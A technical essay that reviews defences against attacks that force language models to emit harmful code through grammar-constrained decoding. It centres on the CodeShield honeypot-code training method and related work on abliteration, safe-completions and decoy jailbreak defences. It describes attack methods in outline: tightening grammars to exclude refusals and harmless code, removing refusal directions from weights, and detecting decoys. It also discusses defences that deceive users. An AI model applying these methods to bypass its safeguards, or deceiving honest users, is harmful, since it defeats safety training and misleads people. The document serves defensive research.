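Economists call a contest with this order of play a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that the leader must be unable to reverse the choice and the follower must see it before moving. A developer who publishes a model's weights meets both conditions, because nobody can recall the weights and an attacker can run them as often as they like. A provider that offers the model only through an API has more freedom, because it can retrain the model and the attacker sees only its answers.

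Moving first can be an advantage. Conitzer gives a small game in which the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose simultaneously, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and picks Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower's better reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing at random, with a 51% chance of Down and a 49% chance of Up, Right is still the follower's better reply, and the leader's average payoff rises to 2.49.

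In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, commitment has no such benefit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose to paper. Committing to play each move a third of the time neither helps nor hurts, as long as the opponent cannot see which move is drawn. Conitzer therefore distinguishes committing to a mixture of moves from picking one move at random and committing to it. A developer who picks one of 1,000 harmless templates at random and trains the model always to use it has committed to a single move, so an attacker can send one request, see the template and exclude it. If the model instead draws a new structure for each answer, the developer has committed to a mixture, and the attacker has to choose the constraint before seeing the draw.

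Hidden draws matter less here than in rock-paper-scissors, though, because the same constraint applies to whatever the model draws. If software always returns the most probable output that the constraint allows, and each of the 1,000 harmless structures is more probable than any harmful output, the attacker gets no harmful output until the constraint has excluded all 1,000. A model that samples gives a harmful answer 1% of the time from the start, and a user can keep asking until one appears. The protection comes from having harmless outputs in reserve, and random drawing doesn't add to it.

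Experiments on image classifiers support the same conclusion. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) took three defences that rely on random noise and fixed the noise in advance. Two were about as robust as the originals. The third kept 76% of its robustness with one fixed noise pattern, and all of it when it alternated among three. Developers of language models rarely get to choose whether to randomise, because anyone who runs downloaded weights decides how to sample from them.

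### What carries over from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small to see, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Most of the game theory about attacks on machine learning comes from research on adversarial examples and on spam filtering, an older, related problem.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled the spam filter as the leader and the spammer as a follower who sees the filter and rewrites messages to get past it. Their model penalises rewriting, because a message that changes too much no longer serves the spammer's purpose. They also explain that a defender should play a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing alone) only if the attacker is rational, the equilibrium is unique, and the attacker knows nothing about the model in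 advance. The last condition fails if the attacker can probe the filter, and likewise if an attacker can query a language model.

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which a defender chooses an image classifier and an attacker can move each image by at most a fixed distance. Each change subtracts a small penalty from the attacker's score, to represent limits such as the number of queries. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices, because once the defender retrains against the best attack, a different attack becomes best. They also proved that for any single classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers performs better in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, their mixture labelled 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained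 on adversarial examples.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of why mixing helps there. Half the inputs are blue and sit at 0 on a line, and the other half are red and sit at −1 or +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −1/2 red, and another labels everything above +1/2 red. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make every input come out wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still get every red input misclassified by moving it to 0. But the attacker has to move a blue input either left or right, and each direction causes an error in only one of the classifiers, so the overall error rate falls from 100% to 75%. Meunier and colleagues also proved that when both sides may randomise, the order of play makes no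 difference to the result.

Several assumptions behind these results fail for output constraints. In this literature, the attacker may change an input only slightly and must not change its true label. Someone who writes a grammar leaves the request unchanged but can remove almost the whole output space at once, so distance doesn't measure the attack's strength. A good enough image classifier can always return the right label because no attacker can remove it, whereas a constraint can remove every right answer. The adversarial-examples game has no equivalent of this case, in which C lies wholly inside H.

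The proofs about classifiers also rely on a mixture's error rate being the average of its members' error rates. This no longer holds when outputs are conditioned on a constraint. Suppose model A produces harmless outputs that satisfy a constraint C with probability 0.5 and never produces harmful ones that do, while model B produces harmful outputs that satisfy C with probability 0.001 and never produces harmless ones that do. If a service picks A or B by coin toss and then enforces C, it returns a harmful output half the time. A single model that averages A's and B's probabilities returns one 0.2% of the time under C, because A's harmless outputs are far more probable than B's harmful ones. The theorem about the order of play therefore can't be applied here without a new proof.

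The two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Brückner and Scheffer give the example of fraudsters, who want profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. Similarly, an attacker who wants working malware gains nothing from a program that only looks malicious, but that program still counts towards the developer's attack success rate (ASR). Real attackers also do not always find the best reply. In the test with ten rounds of tightening, the ASR fell in two of the six comparisons. A perfect attacker could not do worse with more rounds, because they could always keep the first grammar. The results therefore reflect a fallible attacker or chance variation, and the true worst case remains unknown.

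Other parts of the theory fit output constraints well. Pinot and colleagues showed that an attack meant to work on every classifier is never as good as one built for a particular classifier. An ordinary Python grammar is an attack of the general kind, and the grammar without `pass`, which was built for two particular models, did more damage to both. Their result about retraining also describes tightening fairly well, since each new template prompts a new rule.

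Researchers have since applied leader-follower games to language models. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats jailbreaking as such a game, with a defender that anticipates and blocks promising lines of attack. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), finds the approach especially useful for learning from preferences, where the language model can lead and the reward model follow. Solving a game during training protects a system only against the attackers in that game. DataSentinel, a detector of malicious instructions trained this way, later failed against attackers who adapted to it.

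### What a constraint costs

In the example with 1,000 structures, the attacker could exclude harmless outputs without losing any harmful ones. This is seldom possible in practice, because harmful programs use loops, functions and file operations just as harmless ones do. A grammar that excludes loops, for example, also excludes the malware that needs them. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason tightening the constraint achieved so little against varied honeypot code.

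Their argument has a simple mathematical form. Let a rule remove a share a of the probability of harmless outputs and a share b of the probability of harmful ones. The odds of harm then change by a fixed factor:

$$
\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-b}{1-a}
$$

The attacker gains only when a rule removes a larger share of the harmless probability than of the harmful probability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful output, and a rule removes 90% of the harmless probability. If the rule removes none of the harmful probability, the chance of a harmful output rises to about 9%. If it removes half, the chance rises to about 5%. If it removes 90%, the chance stays at 1%, and if it removes more, the chance falls.

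This suggests that the developer should aim for harmless outputs that match the harmful ones in every feature a rule can pick out. Then a and b would be equal for every rule, and no constraint could change the rate. Variety alone doesn't achieve this. Zhang and colleagues drew their honeypot code from a general collection of programs without regard to the request, so it may well differ from malware in ways that a rule could exploit.

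An attacker can look for such a difference by excluding features of the harmless outputs or by requiring features of the harmful ones. The two are logically equivalent, since a rule that requires a feature excludes every output without it. But the attacker can decide what to exclude just by looking at what the model returned, whereas deciding what to require takes knowledge of what a working harmful program contains.

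| Constraint | What the attacker has to know | What the model still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary grammar | The programming language | The whole program |
| A grammar that also excludes harmless answers seen so far | What the model's harmless answers look like | The whole program |
| A grammar that requires features of the harmful program | How such a program works in outline | The details |
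| A grammar that spells the program out | The program | Nothing |

Knowledge is likely to be the hardest requirement for an attacker to meet, because the others are getting easier. An ordinary grammar is free to download. Seeing a model's harmless answers takes queries, and for 1,000 equally likely structures an attacker would need about 4,600 queries on average to see 990, which is tedious by hand but easy with a script. Each new grammar also used to need lengthy preparation before the software could apply it, which made frequent revision impractical. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents an algorithm that greatly reduces this preparation while keeping the masking fast. It also cites earlier work in which a language model predicts a suitable grammar from the prompt. A language model also wrote all the revisions in the ten-round test.

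A language model could in principle also supply the outline of a harmful program, which would make it easier to write constraints that require features. If that model has safety training, the attacker first has to get past it. An openly available model with weak refusals might be enough, since an outline takes less skill than a finished program. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They instead instructed their attacker to exclude the harmless behaviour it had just seen.

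### When the constraint contains the answer

A constraint that permits only texts in H defeats every policy, but writing one may take so much knowledge that the attacker has little left to gain. In the extreme case, a grammar permits only one text, a finished malicious program. The model is certain to return that program, but the attacker gains nothing because writing the grammar required already having it.

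*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this for innocent purposes. The user supplies a reference program, and the tool lets the model write only programs that are equivalent to it under a set of rewriting rules. If the reference program were malicious, every permitted output would be malicious too, and no safety training could prevent it. The attacker would get only a rewritten copy, which might be useful if, for example, a virus scanner didn't recognise it, but they would not learn how to do anything new.

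If a constraint allows N outputs, the model can add at most log₂ N bits of information per answer, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The toy SQL grammar with sixteen valid queries allows at most four bits, and a two-item list allows at most one.

Even if each yes-or-no answer reveals little, twenty are enough to single out one possibility among about a million, so a person who can list the candidates might use a model to choose between them. The game is also limited because it sorts outputs into harmful and harmless by their text, while a "yes" is useful to the attacker only if it is a reliable guide to the truth. A model that answered such questions at random would be safe while obeying the constraint, even though a harmful model might give the same answers.

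Developers should worry most about constraints that fall between a bare grammar and a finished program. Many people could describe the parts of a harmful program without being able to write the hardest one. They could fix the easy parts in the constraint and leave a gap for the hard part. The constraint would then contain most of the answer's text but little of its value. The coverage requirement still applies, and the harmless outputs that satisfy the constraint are programs that keep the fixed parts and put something useless in the gap. A model whose only harmless code consists of unrelated programs has no harmless output that satisfies the constraint.

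### Why grammars describe form better than meaning

A rule such as "only programs that steal passwords" would let an attacker push the model into H with little effort, but grammars cannot express rules of that kind. Nagy and colleagues point out that context-free grammars, the usual kind, cannot even express type safety, which forbids a program from, for example, dividing a number by a word.

Most failures in compiling generated code are type errors, which a grammar does not catch, according to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), which draws on earlier work. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) reports a small trial in which Qwen3 models wrote programs to answer questions about pictures. With only the grammar enforced, at best 61% of the programs satisfied the rules about meaning. When the software also enforced some of those rules during generation, the lowest result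 was 73%. No model reached 100%, possibly because some programs had begun in a way that left no meaningful completion.

Tools that enforce meaning are improving, and each improvement expands the range of constraints an attacker could write. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) connects the decoding software to automatic solvers that analyse what a partly written program will do. For example, the system lets a C program divide by a variable only if it can establish that the variable is not zero. It also checks for the use of null pointers (references to no valid memory) and of variables that have no value yet. When the solver cannot decide, the system either rejects the token or carries on and checks again later.

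These properties are narrow and exactly defined, unlike "steals passwords". Nagy and colleagues also note that no algorithm can always tell whether an unfinished program can still be completed to satisfy a rule about meaning, even if the rule is easy to check on a finished program. ChopChop avoids this problem by having the user write procedures that narrow down the possible programs, and those procedures may be approximate. So an attacker who wanted to constrain meaning would need to define the harmful behaviour precisely and have the skill to encode it.

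Defenders can exploit the weakness of grammars because harm often depends on details that a grammar treats as interchangeable. A program that deletes every file in a folder is harmless if the folder holds temporary files, but not if it holds somebody's work. The two programs can be identical except for the folder's name, and an ordinary grammar accepts any name. As long as a rule restricts only form, a harmful program will usually have a harmless version that obeys the same rule but uses a different name, address or number. An attacker can exclude the harmless version by writing the dangerous detail into the grammar, but must know that detail first.

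If this argument is right, constraints that an attacker can practically write and that allow only outputs in H should be rare. The contest then depends mostly on how likely the model is to choose a harmless output when the constraint allows one. A harmless program is little help if the model gives it a thousandth of the probability of the harmful version. The standard safety preference pairs never rank one program above another, so they don't directly train the model to prefer the harmless one.

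## Training a model to give many different harmless outputs

### Why one harmless form fails

A developer can fill this gap by adding harmless programs to the preference pairs. The simplest way is to choose one harmless answer, such as an empty statement or a comment that declines the request, and train the model to give it whenever it has to write code. GPT-5 already did something similar under a Python grammar, and adding a single rule against `pass` raised its ASR on RMCBench from 55.49% to 70.30%.

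The rule barely hindered the attacker. Python has `pass` for places where the syntax requires a statement but the programmer has nothing to put there, and a bare number would work as well. Malware can therefore do without `pass`, and it can do without comments too. Forbidding either removes a large share of the probability of harmless outputs but hardly any of the probability of harmful ones, which is when tightening the constraint helps the attacker most.

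Zhang and colleagues conclude that honeypot code must not carry out any part of the malicious request, and that its structure must vary so much that a rule excluding most of it would also exclude what malware needs. CodeShield is their method for training a model to produce such code.

### Building the preference pairs

CodeShield needs malicious requests, so Zhang and colleagues used the model Qwen3-32B to pick out requests for malicious code from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety-training data. Because the resulting 744 prompts were too few, they used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to expand the set to 2,000.

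Each prompt then gets seven answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the first, a refusal in prose. The second is a harmful program, which Zhang and colleagues produce by running their own attack, with the Python grammar switched on, against the model they are about to train. The other five are snippets of ordinary code from OpenCodeInstruct, a large collection of programming tasks with solutions. The software picks them at random regardless of the prompt, so a request for a password stealer might come with a program that sorts a list. The number of snippets per prompt is K, here 5.

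The answers have a fixed order of preference:

$$
\text{refusal} \succ \text{honeypot code} \succ \text{harmful code}
$$

Each snippet appears in two pairs, ranked below the refusal in one and above the harmful program in the other. This gives ten pairs per prompt and 20,000 in total. No pair compares the refusal directly with the harmful program, because the other two comparisons already imply that the refusal ranks higher.

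The harmful side of these training pairs probably includes some harmless samples, since the judge rated only about 83% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's outputs under the grammar as harmful on the test sets.

Zhang and colleagues then train the model on the pairs for one pass with standard DPO. They also train it on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks from OpenCodeInstruct, each with its proper solution. The preference pairs contain only malicious requests, and without the ordinary tasks the model might learn to answer any request for code with something unrelated.

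### Why one order produces two behaviours

The model gets no signal that a grammar is active, because masking happens after it computes its probabilities. Training therefore can't give it one rule for free text and another for constrained output. Training can only shape a single set of probabilities, and the mask then determines which tokens can be chosen.

For example, a hypothetical model might refuse a malicious request 97% of the time and write code the other 3%, with nine in ten of those programs being harmful.

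| Training | Refusal | Harmless code | Harmful code | Harm in free text | Harm under a code grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 2.7% | 90% |
| Standard, but stronger | 0.9997 | 0.00003 | 0.00027 | 0.027% | 90% |
| With honeypot pairs | 0.97 | 0.0297 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 1% |

The pairs that rank a refusal above a harmless snippet keep the probability of refusal at 97%. Without them, the model might answer a malicious request in an ordinary chat with a sorting routine instead of a refusal. The pairs that rank a harmless snippet above a harmful program shift probability from harmful programs to harmless snippets within the remaining 3%. Users don't see this effect in free text, but when a grammar rules out refusals, the model can only produce outputs from that 3%.

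DPO doesn't guarantee this outcome, because its formula rewards change relative to the frozen copy, regardless of which answer ends up more probable. With β at 0.1, a model satisfies a pair with 99% confidence once the snippet's probability has grown about 10²⁰ times relative to the harmful program's. The probability of a program is a product of many token probabilities, so if both programs are 200 tokens long, a relative shift of about 26% per token is enough. But a random snippet may have started out far more than 10²⁰ times less probable than a program the model wrote itself, and it would then still be the less probable of the two. The method works only if the model generalises from the pairs, so that the combined probability of harmless programs exceeds that of harmful ones after a malicious request, and this has to be tested by experiment.

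### Results on three models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B in this way. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model with the same data and settings but without honeypot code, so the preferred answer was always a refusal and the other was always harmful code. The table gives averages over RMCBench and MalwareBench, in per cent.

| Model | Added training | ASR, free text | MR, free text | ASR, code grammar | MR, code grammar |
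|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 28.36 | 22.05 | 83.11 | 54.12 |
| | Refusals only | 5.41 | 3.71 | 77.39 | 45.03 |
| | CodeShield | 2.08 | 0.80 | 5.57 | 2.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.88 | 43.50 | 84.28 | 55.49 |
| | Refusals only | 34.33 | 17.18 | 45.53 | 26.42 |
| | CodeShield | 22.60 | 8.62 | 5.61 | 1.87 |
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 54.46 | 35.21 | 66.74 | 32.91 |
| | Refusals only | 9.52 | 3.41 | 46.64 | 24.34 |
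| | CodeShield | 4.82 | 1.70 | 7.87 | 3.34 |

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B closely match the hypothetical example. Refusal-only training cut the model's ASR on plain requests by four fifths, so a developer who tested it without a grammar would have thought the training had worked. But under the grammar, the model was nearly as harmful as it had been before training.

The other two models fit less well. Refusal-only training lowered the ASR under the grammar by about 39 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 20 on LLaMA3-8B. This is not too surprising, because the training pairs in that comparison make harmful programs less likely and leave harmless ones alone, which changes the ratio between them. It is unclear why this helped the general Qwen model so much and the coding version so little. Zhang and colleagues' description of refusal-only training as largely ineffective under a grammar fits only one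 of the three models. Adding honeypot code lowered the ASR much further on all three, to below 8%.

After CodeShield, Qwen2.5-7B unexpectedly has a higher ASR in free text (22.60%) than under the grammar (5.61%), so an attacker would succeed more often without the grammar. One possible reason is that the harmful samples in the training pairs were bare programs. A harmful answer in free text usually surrounds its code with explanation, and training did not penalise answers in that form.

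A low ASR also doesn't show what the model returned instead. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) complain that defences in a neighbouring field get credit for evasive, off-topic or incoherent replies, because a harm score counts all of these as safe. CodeShield is meant to produce off-topic replies, but a model that had learned to emit broken fragments would get the same score. The coding tests make a general collapse unlikely, but they don't show what the model writes after a malicious request.

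### Does variety do the work?

The comparison with refusal-only training shows that ranking harmless code above harmful code helps. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on one fixed harmless program, so we can't conclude from their comparison that the harmless code has to be varied.

The paper tested K, the number of snippets per prompt, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 on the two Qwen models. The attack success rate (ASR) under the grammar tended to fall as K rose, while scores on ordinary coding tasks barely changed. The paper interprets this as support for sampling several snippets.

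However, the model might do better with K = 10 than with K = 1 just because it trains for longer. Raising K increases the number of preference pairs from 4,000 to 40,000, and training makes one pass through all of them. Even with K = 1, each prompt gets its own random snippet, so the model sees up to 2,000 different programs rather than a fixed template. A cleaner experiment would hold the number of pairs constant and vary only the number of distinct snippets, down to a single one.

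The case for training a model to give many different harmless outputs rests mainly on GPT-5's results with `pass`, the number of harmless outputs an attacker would have to exclude, and the test in which an attacker tightened the grammar against CodeShield for up to ten rounds.

### The cost to ordinary coding

Safety training often makes a model worse at its normal work. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, and MBPP, which has 974. The main measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. These are the averages over both sets, in per cent.

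| Model | No added training | Refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.60 | 65.43 | 66.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.29 | 44.93 | 51.53 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 53.70 | 45.15 | 46.92 |

LLaMA3-8B's score fell from 53.70% to 46.92%, a loss of about an eighth. Zhang and colleagues call the overall effect acceptable, but a company that sells a coding assistant might disagree. Refusal-only training lowered the same model's score even more, so the honeypot pairs don't seem to be the cause. The drop probably comes from something the two kinds of training share.

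Qwen2.5-7B improved, mostly because its MBPP score rose from 37.40% to 44.93%. Zhang and colleagues credit the 40,000 ordinary tasks. But the refusal-only copy's MBPP score fell to 31.53%, so if it had the same tasks, they can't fully explain the gain. With three attempts per problem instead of one, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solves fewer problems after CodeShield (80.88%) than after refusal-only training (82.10%) or before either (83.51%). Differences of a point or two in these tables may not mean much.

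A model trained to answer suspicious requests with unrelated code will sometimes do the same with legitimate requests, such as a network administrator's request for a port scanner, which looks like an intruder's. This error matters most for this defence, but HumanEval and MBPP can't measure it because their exercises are plainly innocent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

### Longer refusals

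CodeShield adds code to the set of harmless outputs. Other researchers have added more varied prose, mostly for reasons unrelated to grammars.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, wanted to protect models from an attack on their weights. Abliteration works because a model's internal activations differ in a consistent way between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. The attacker averages the activations over a set of harmful prompts, subtracts the average over harmless ones, and scales the difference to length one. This gives a direction r. The attacker then edits the model's output matrices W so that they can no longer write anything along that direction:

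$$
W \;\rightarrow\; (I - r r^{\top})\, W
$$

The edit needs no training, and the model mostly stops refusing. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that short, formulaic refusals make refusal easy to remove, because they concentrate its signal in one place. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response contains a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason, in that order. They then trained three small models on these prompts and refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and their answers.

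On 550 harmful questions, abliteration cut the refusal rate of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 20.7%, but cut the rate of the version trained on extended refusals only to 92.7%. The rates of the original Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell from about 93% to around 14%. The rates of the versions trained on extended refusals fell from 100% to 96.7% and 90.9%, respectively.

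Some of those surviving refusals may be incoherent answers, because the judge sorted answers only into safe and unsafe, a kind of scoring that Brugere and colleagues object to. Editing had damaged the models. Only 89.1% of the edited Llama's answers were coherent, and the smallest Qwen model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, nearly doubled. Brugere and colleagues also argue that defences of this family leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model, so an attacker can estimate a new direction. However, the six earlier defences they tested did not include extended refusals.

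Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test output constraints, and a code grammar would exclude an extended refusal as completely as a short one. Extended refusals might do better against an attack that only forbids certain openings. An overview of email spoofing begins differently from an overview of shoplifting, so a list of thirty forbidden openings would no longer cover most refusals. The attacker could respond by forbidding the apology in the middle instead. The model would then be partway through a helpful-sounding text about a harmful topic, with no way to switch to a refusal.

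### Partial answers

OpenAI has moved away from treating refusal as the only safe response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method the company built into GPT-5. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, which a user can easily reword. The older model o3 gave full calculations for igniting a firework compound at a distance when asked neutrally, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same numbers.

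Safe-completion training judges the answer. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response, namely a full answer, a partial one that stays at a general level, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$
r = h \cdot s
$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the explanation. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a refusal that gives clear reasons.

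Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the other model's. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers in the two more serious classes of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

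*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier technique, SafeSteer, that adjusts the model's activations during generation to steer it towards safe content. *ALTSTEER* itself keeps the refusal and shapes the text around it into an explanation with constructive alternatives. This text is still prose, so a grammar that allows only code would exclude it.

Yuan and colleagues did not test safe completions against output constraints, but Zhang and colleagues in effect did, because GPT-5 was one of their targets. The grammar raised GPT-5's ASR on RMCBench from 32% to 55%, the smallest rise among the five models they reached through APIs. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this resistance came from safe completions. GPT-5's most common harmless answer was an empty statement, which does not give the user a helpful partial solution.

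The way the reward is calculated may be one reason this training might not carry over. A harmful program scores zero because s is 0. An unrelated program is safe but doesn't help the person asking. Yuan and colleagues' evaluation rubric gives off-topic answers the lowest helpfulness grade, the same as bare refusals. If the reward model grades the same way, the unrelated program also scores close to zero, and reinforcement learning would do little to favour honeypot code over malware.

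If OpenAI ran the same training with a grammar switched on, the best-scoring output would probably be a program that does the innocent parts of the job and leaves out the dangerous one. This program would meet the coverage requirement better than a random snippet, because it shares imports, function names and general shape with the malicious program and would therefore still be allowed by a rule that requires those features. But it may be partly useful to an attacker who can write the missing piece. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the code implements even part of the malicious request, so some partial programs would count as failures of the defence by their measure.

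### Decoy answers

The word "honeypot" comes from network security, where it means a decoy computer system that looks worth attacking. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s to keep intruders busy and watch how they work, according to *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). Several teams have applied the idea to chatbots more literally than CodeShield does, with replies meant to fool the attacker.

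The most elaborate of these defences is HoneyTrap (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind AttackPrefixTree). It surrounds the protected model with four language-model agents. One stalls suspicious users with short delays and vague replies. Another gives them detailed, technical-sounding text that doesn't help them. The third records the attacker's methods, and the fourth coordinates the other three.

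The test used 100 conversations in which an attacker works up to a harmful request over 3 to 10 turns. With HoneyTrap, the average attack success rate was 6.4% on GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.7% on GPT-4, 9.4% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14.0% on Llama 3.1. With the best of four rival defences, the rates were 11.4%, 11.8%, 26.4% and 22.2% on the same models. All four models were old by the time the paper came out. HoneyTrap also reports misleading attackers in 53% to 67% of conversations, but the test did not measure what attackers believed. A judge graded every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). A conversation counted as misleading the attacker if any reply scored exactly 2, and as a successful attack if any reply scored 4 or more, so the same conversation could count as both.

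Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, aim at a narrower target. Many automated attacks rewrite a prompt again and again, and use a judge model to decide when they have succeeded. A refusal tells such an attack to keep going. Their system, ProAct, waits until the protected model refuses and replaces the refusal with a fake success, for example meaningless text in Morse code that claims to be the instructions requested. A second model checks the fake and sends it back for revision until it is convincing. Zhao and colleagues write the goal as making this quantity equal to 1:

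$$
S_j(r)\,\bigl(1 - S_g(r)\bigr)
$$

Here S_j is 1 if the attacker's judge considers the reply r harmful, and S_g is 1 if r is actually harmful. The defence works only when the attacker's judge is wrong. Against X-Teaming, a strong multi-turn attack, ProAct lowered the ASR on HarmBench requests from 100% to 9% for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 54% to 29% for GPT-5-mini.

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, use decoys to find out what a user wants. A small "bait" model adds a follow-up question to each cautious reply that a person with bad intentions might answer revealingly. In a preliminary test, the system stopped 98.05% of attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences. The test set contained no innocent conversations, so the result doesn't show how many of those the system would also have stopped.

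None of the three teams tested a decoy against an output constraint. ProAct would have particular difficulty with one, because its usual trigger is a refusal and a code grammar prevents refusals, though Zhao and colleagues allow other triggers, such as a filter on the user's prompt. All three systems run on the provider's servers, so someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. CodeShield's behaviour is in the weights, so any downloaded copy includes it.

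### The honesty objection

An obvious objection to these methods is that the model deceives people. HoneyTrap explicitly instructs its second agent to make the attacker believe that a jailbreak is about to succeed. Few people will object to deceiving an attacker, but the system has to guess who the attackers are, so it may also deceive ordinary users.

A security engineer using a tool that enforces a Python grammar might ask for a program that tests her own company's login page. If the model treats the request as malicious, CodeShield's training leads it to return something like a temperature converter. The code parses, no error appears, and the tool may run it. After a refusal, she would at least have known to rephrase the request or look elsewhere. Instead, she may conclude that the model is bad at programming, or not notice the problem for some time.

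Most decoys could easily go to honest people. Suppose one coding request in 1,000 is malicious, and the model wrongly flags one honest request in 200. Out of a million requests, about 1,000 would be malicious and about 5,000 would be honest but flagged, so honest people would receive five out of six decoys.

ProAct makes the problem more widespread because it acts on every refusal, with or without a grammar. Zhao and colleagues say it doesn't reduce usefulness, but they measured this on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions about matters such as format and gives them little reason to refuse. The people at risk are those whom the model refuses by mistake. Someone who asks how to store two dangerous chemicals safely could get hurt if they receive convincing nonsense, whereas a mistaken refusal would only annoy them.

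The best reply on CodeShield's behalf is that it always ranks an honest refusal above a decoy. The model falls back on honeypot code only when the user's settings have made a refusal impossible, which leaves a choice between harmful code, useless code and no code. Honeypot code such as a temperature converter also doesn't assert anything false. Anyone who reads it can see that it isn't what they asked for, and the defence doesn't depend on fooling them, so "honeypot" is arguably the wrong word. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, the defence works as long as S_g is 0, however the attacker's judge rates the reply.

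I find this reply convincing for a person who reads the code and much less so for a pipeline that runs it.

 The engineer's tool would still accept the temperature converter without complaint.

A developer could reduce the harm by adding a step to the order, between the refusal and the unrelated snippets. At this step the model would write a program that only stops with an error message saying that the model declined the request. An ordinary grammar allows such programs, so an honest user would normally see the message. Zhang and colleagues reject refusal comments because an attacker can forbid them, but that objection applies to a model that has no other harmless output. Here, an attacker who excluded the message would get the unrelated snippets next. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model this way, so it is unknown whether the extra step would weaken the rest of the defence. A provider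 that controls the software can instead send an explicit refusal signal outside the constrained text.

### How attackers recognise decoys

Attackers have long seen through network defenders' decoys. Bridges and colleagues sort the ways they do it into four lasting kinds. One is to look for content that doesn't fit, such as a supposedly busy server with no personal files, or a small device that claims to run several large databases. Default settings are a particular weakness. In one study they describe, researchers wrote 20 signatures for the standard replies of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 such honeypots on the internet. Fixed replies gave those systems away for the same reason that `pass` failed GPT-5. Bridges and colleagues also cite experts who think simple honeypots will probably never convince a skilled human.

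Automated attackers are easier to fool unless they are told what to look for. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, gave AI attackers a set of network targets that included honeypots. The attackers correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without special instructions, and 97% when their prompt listed the known signs of a honeypot. These honeypots were decoy servers, so the figures don't apply directly to decoy answers.

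Honeypot code should be even easier to recognise, because the attacker knows what they asked for. They can read the program, run it in an isolated environment, or ask another language model whether it does what they requested. Zhang and colleagues' judge makes this last check when computing the malicious rate, and its verdicts matched a human's 85% of the time.

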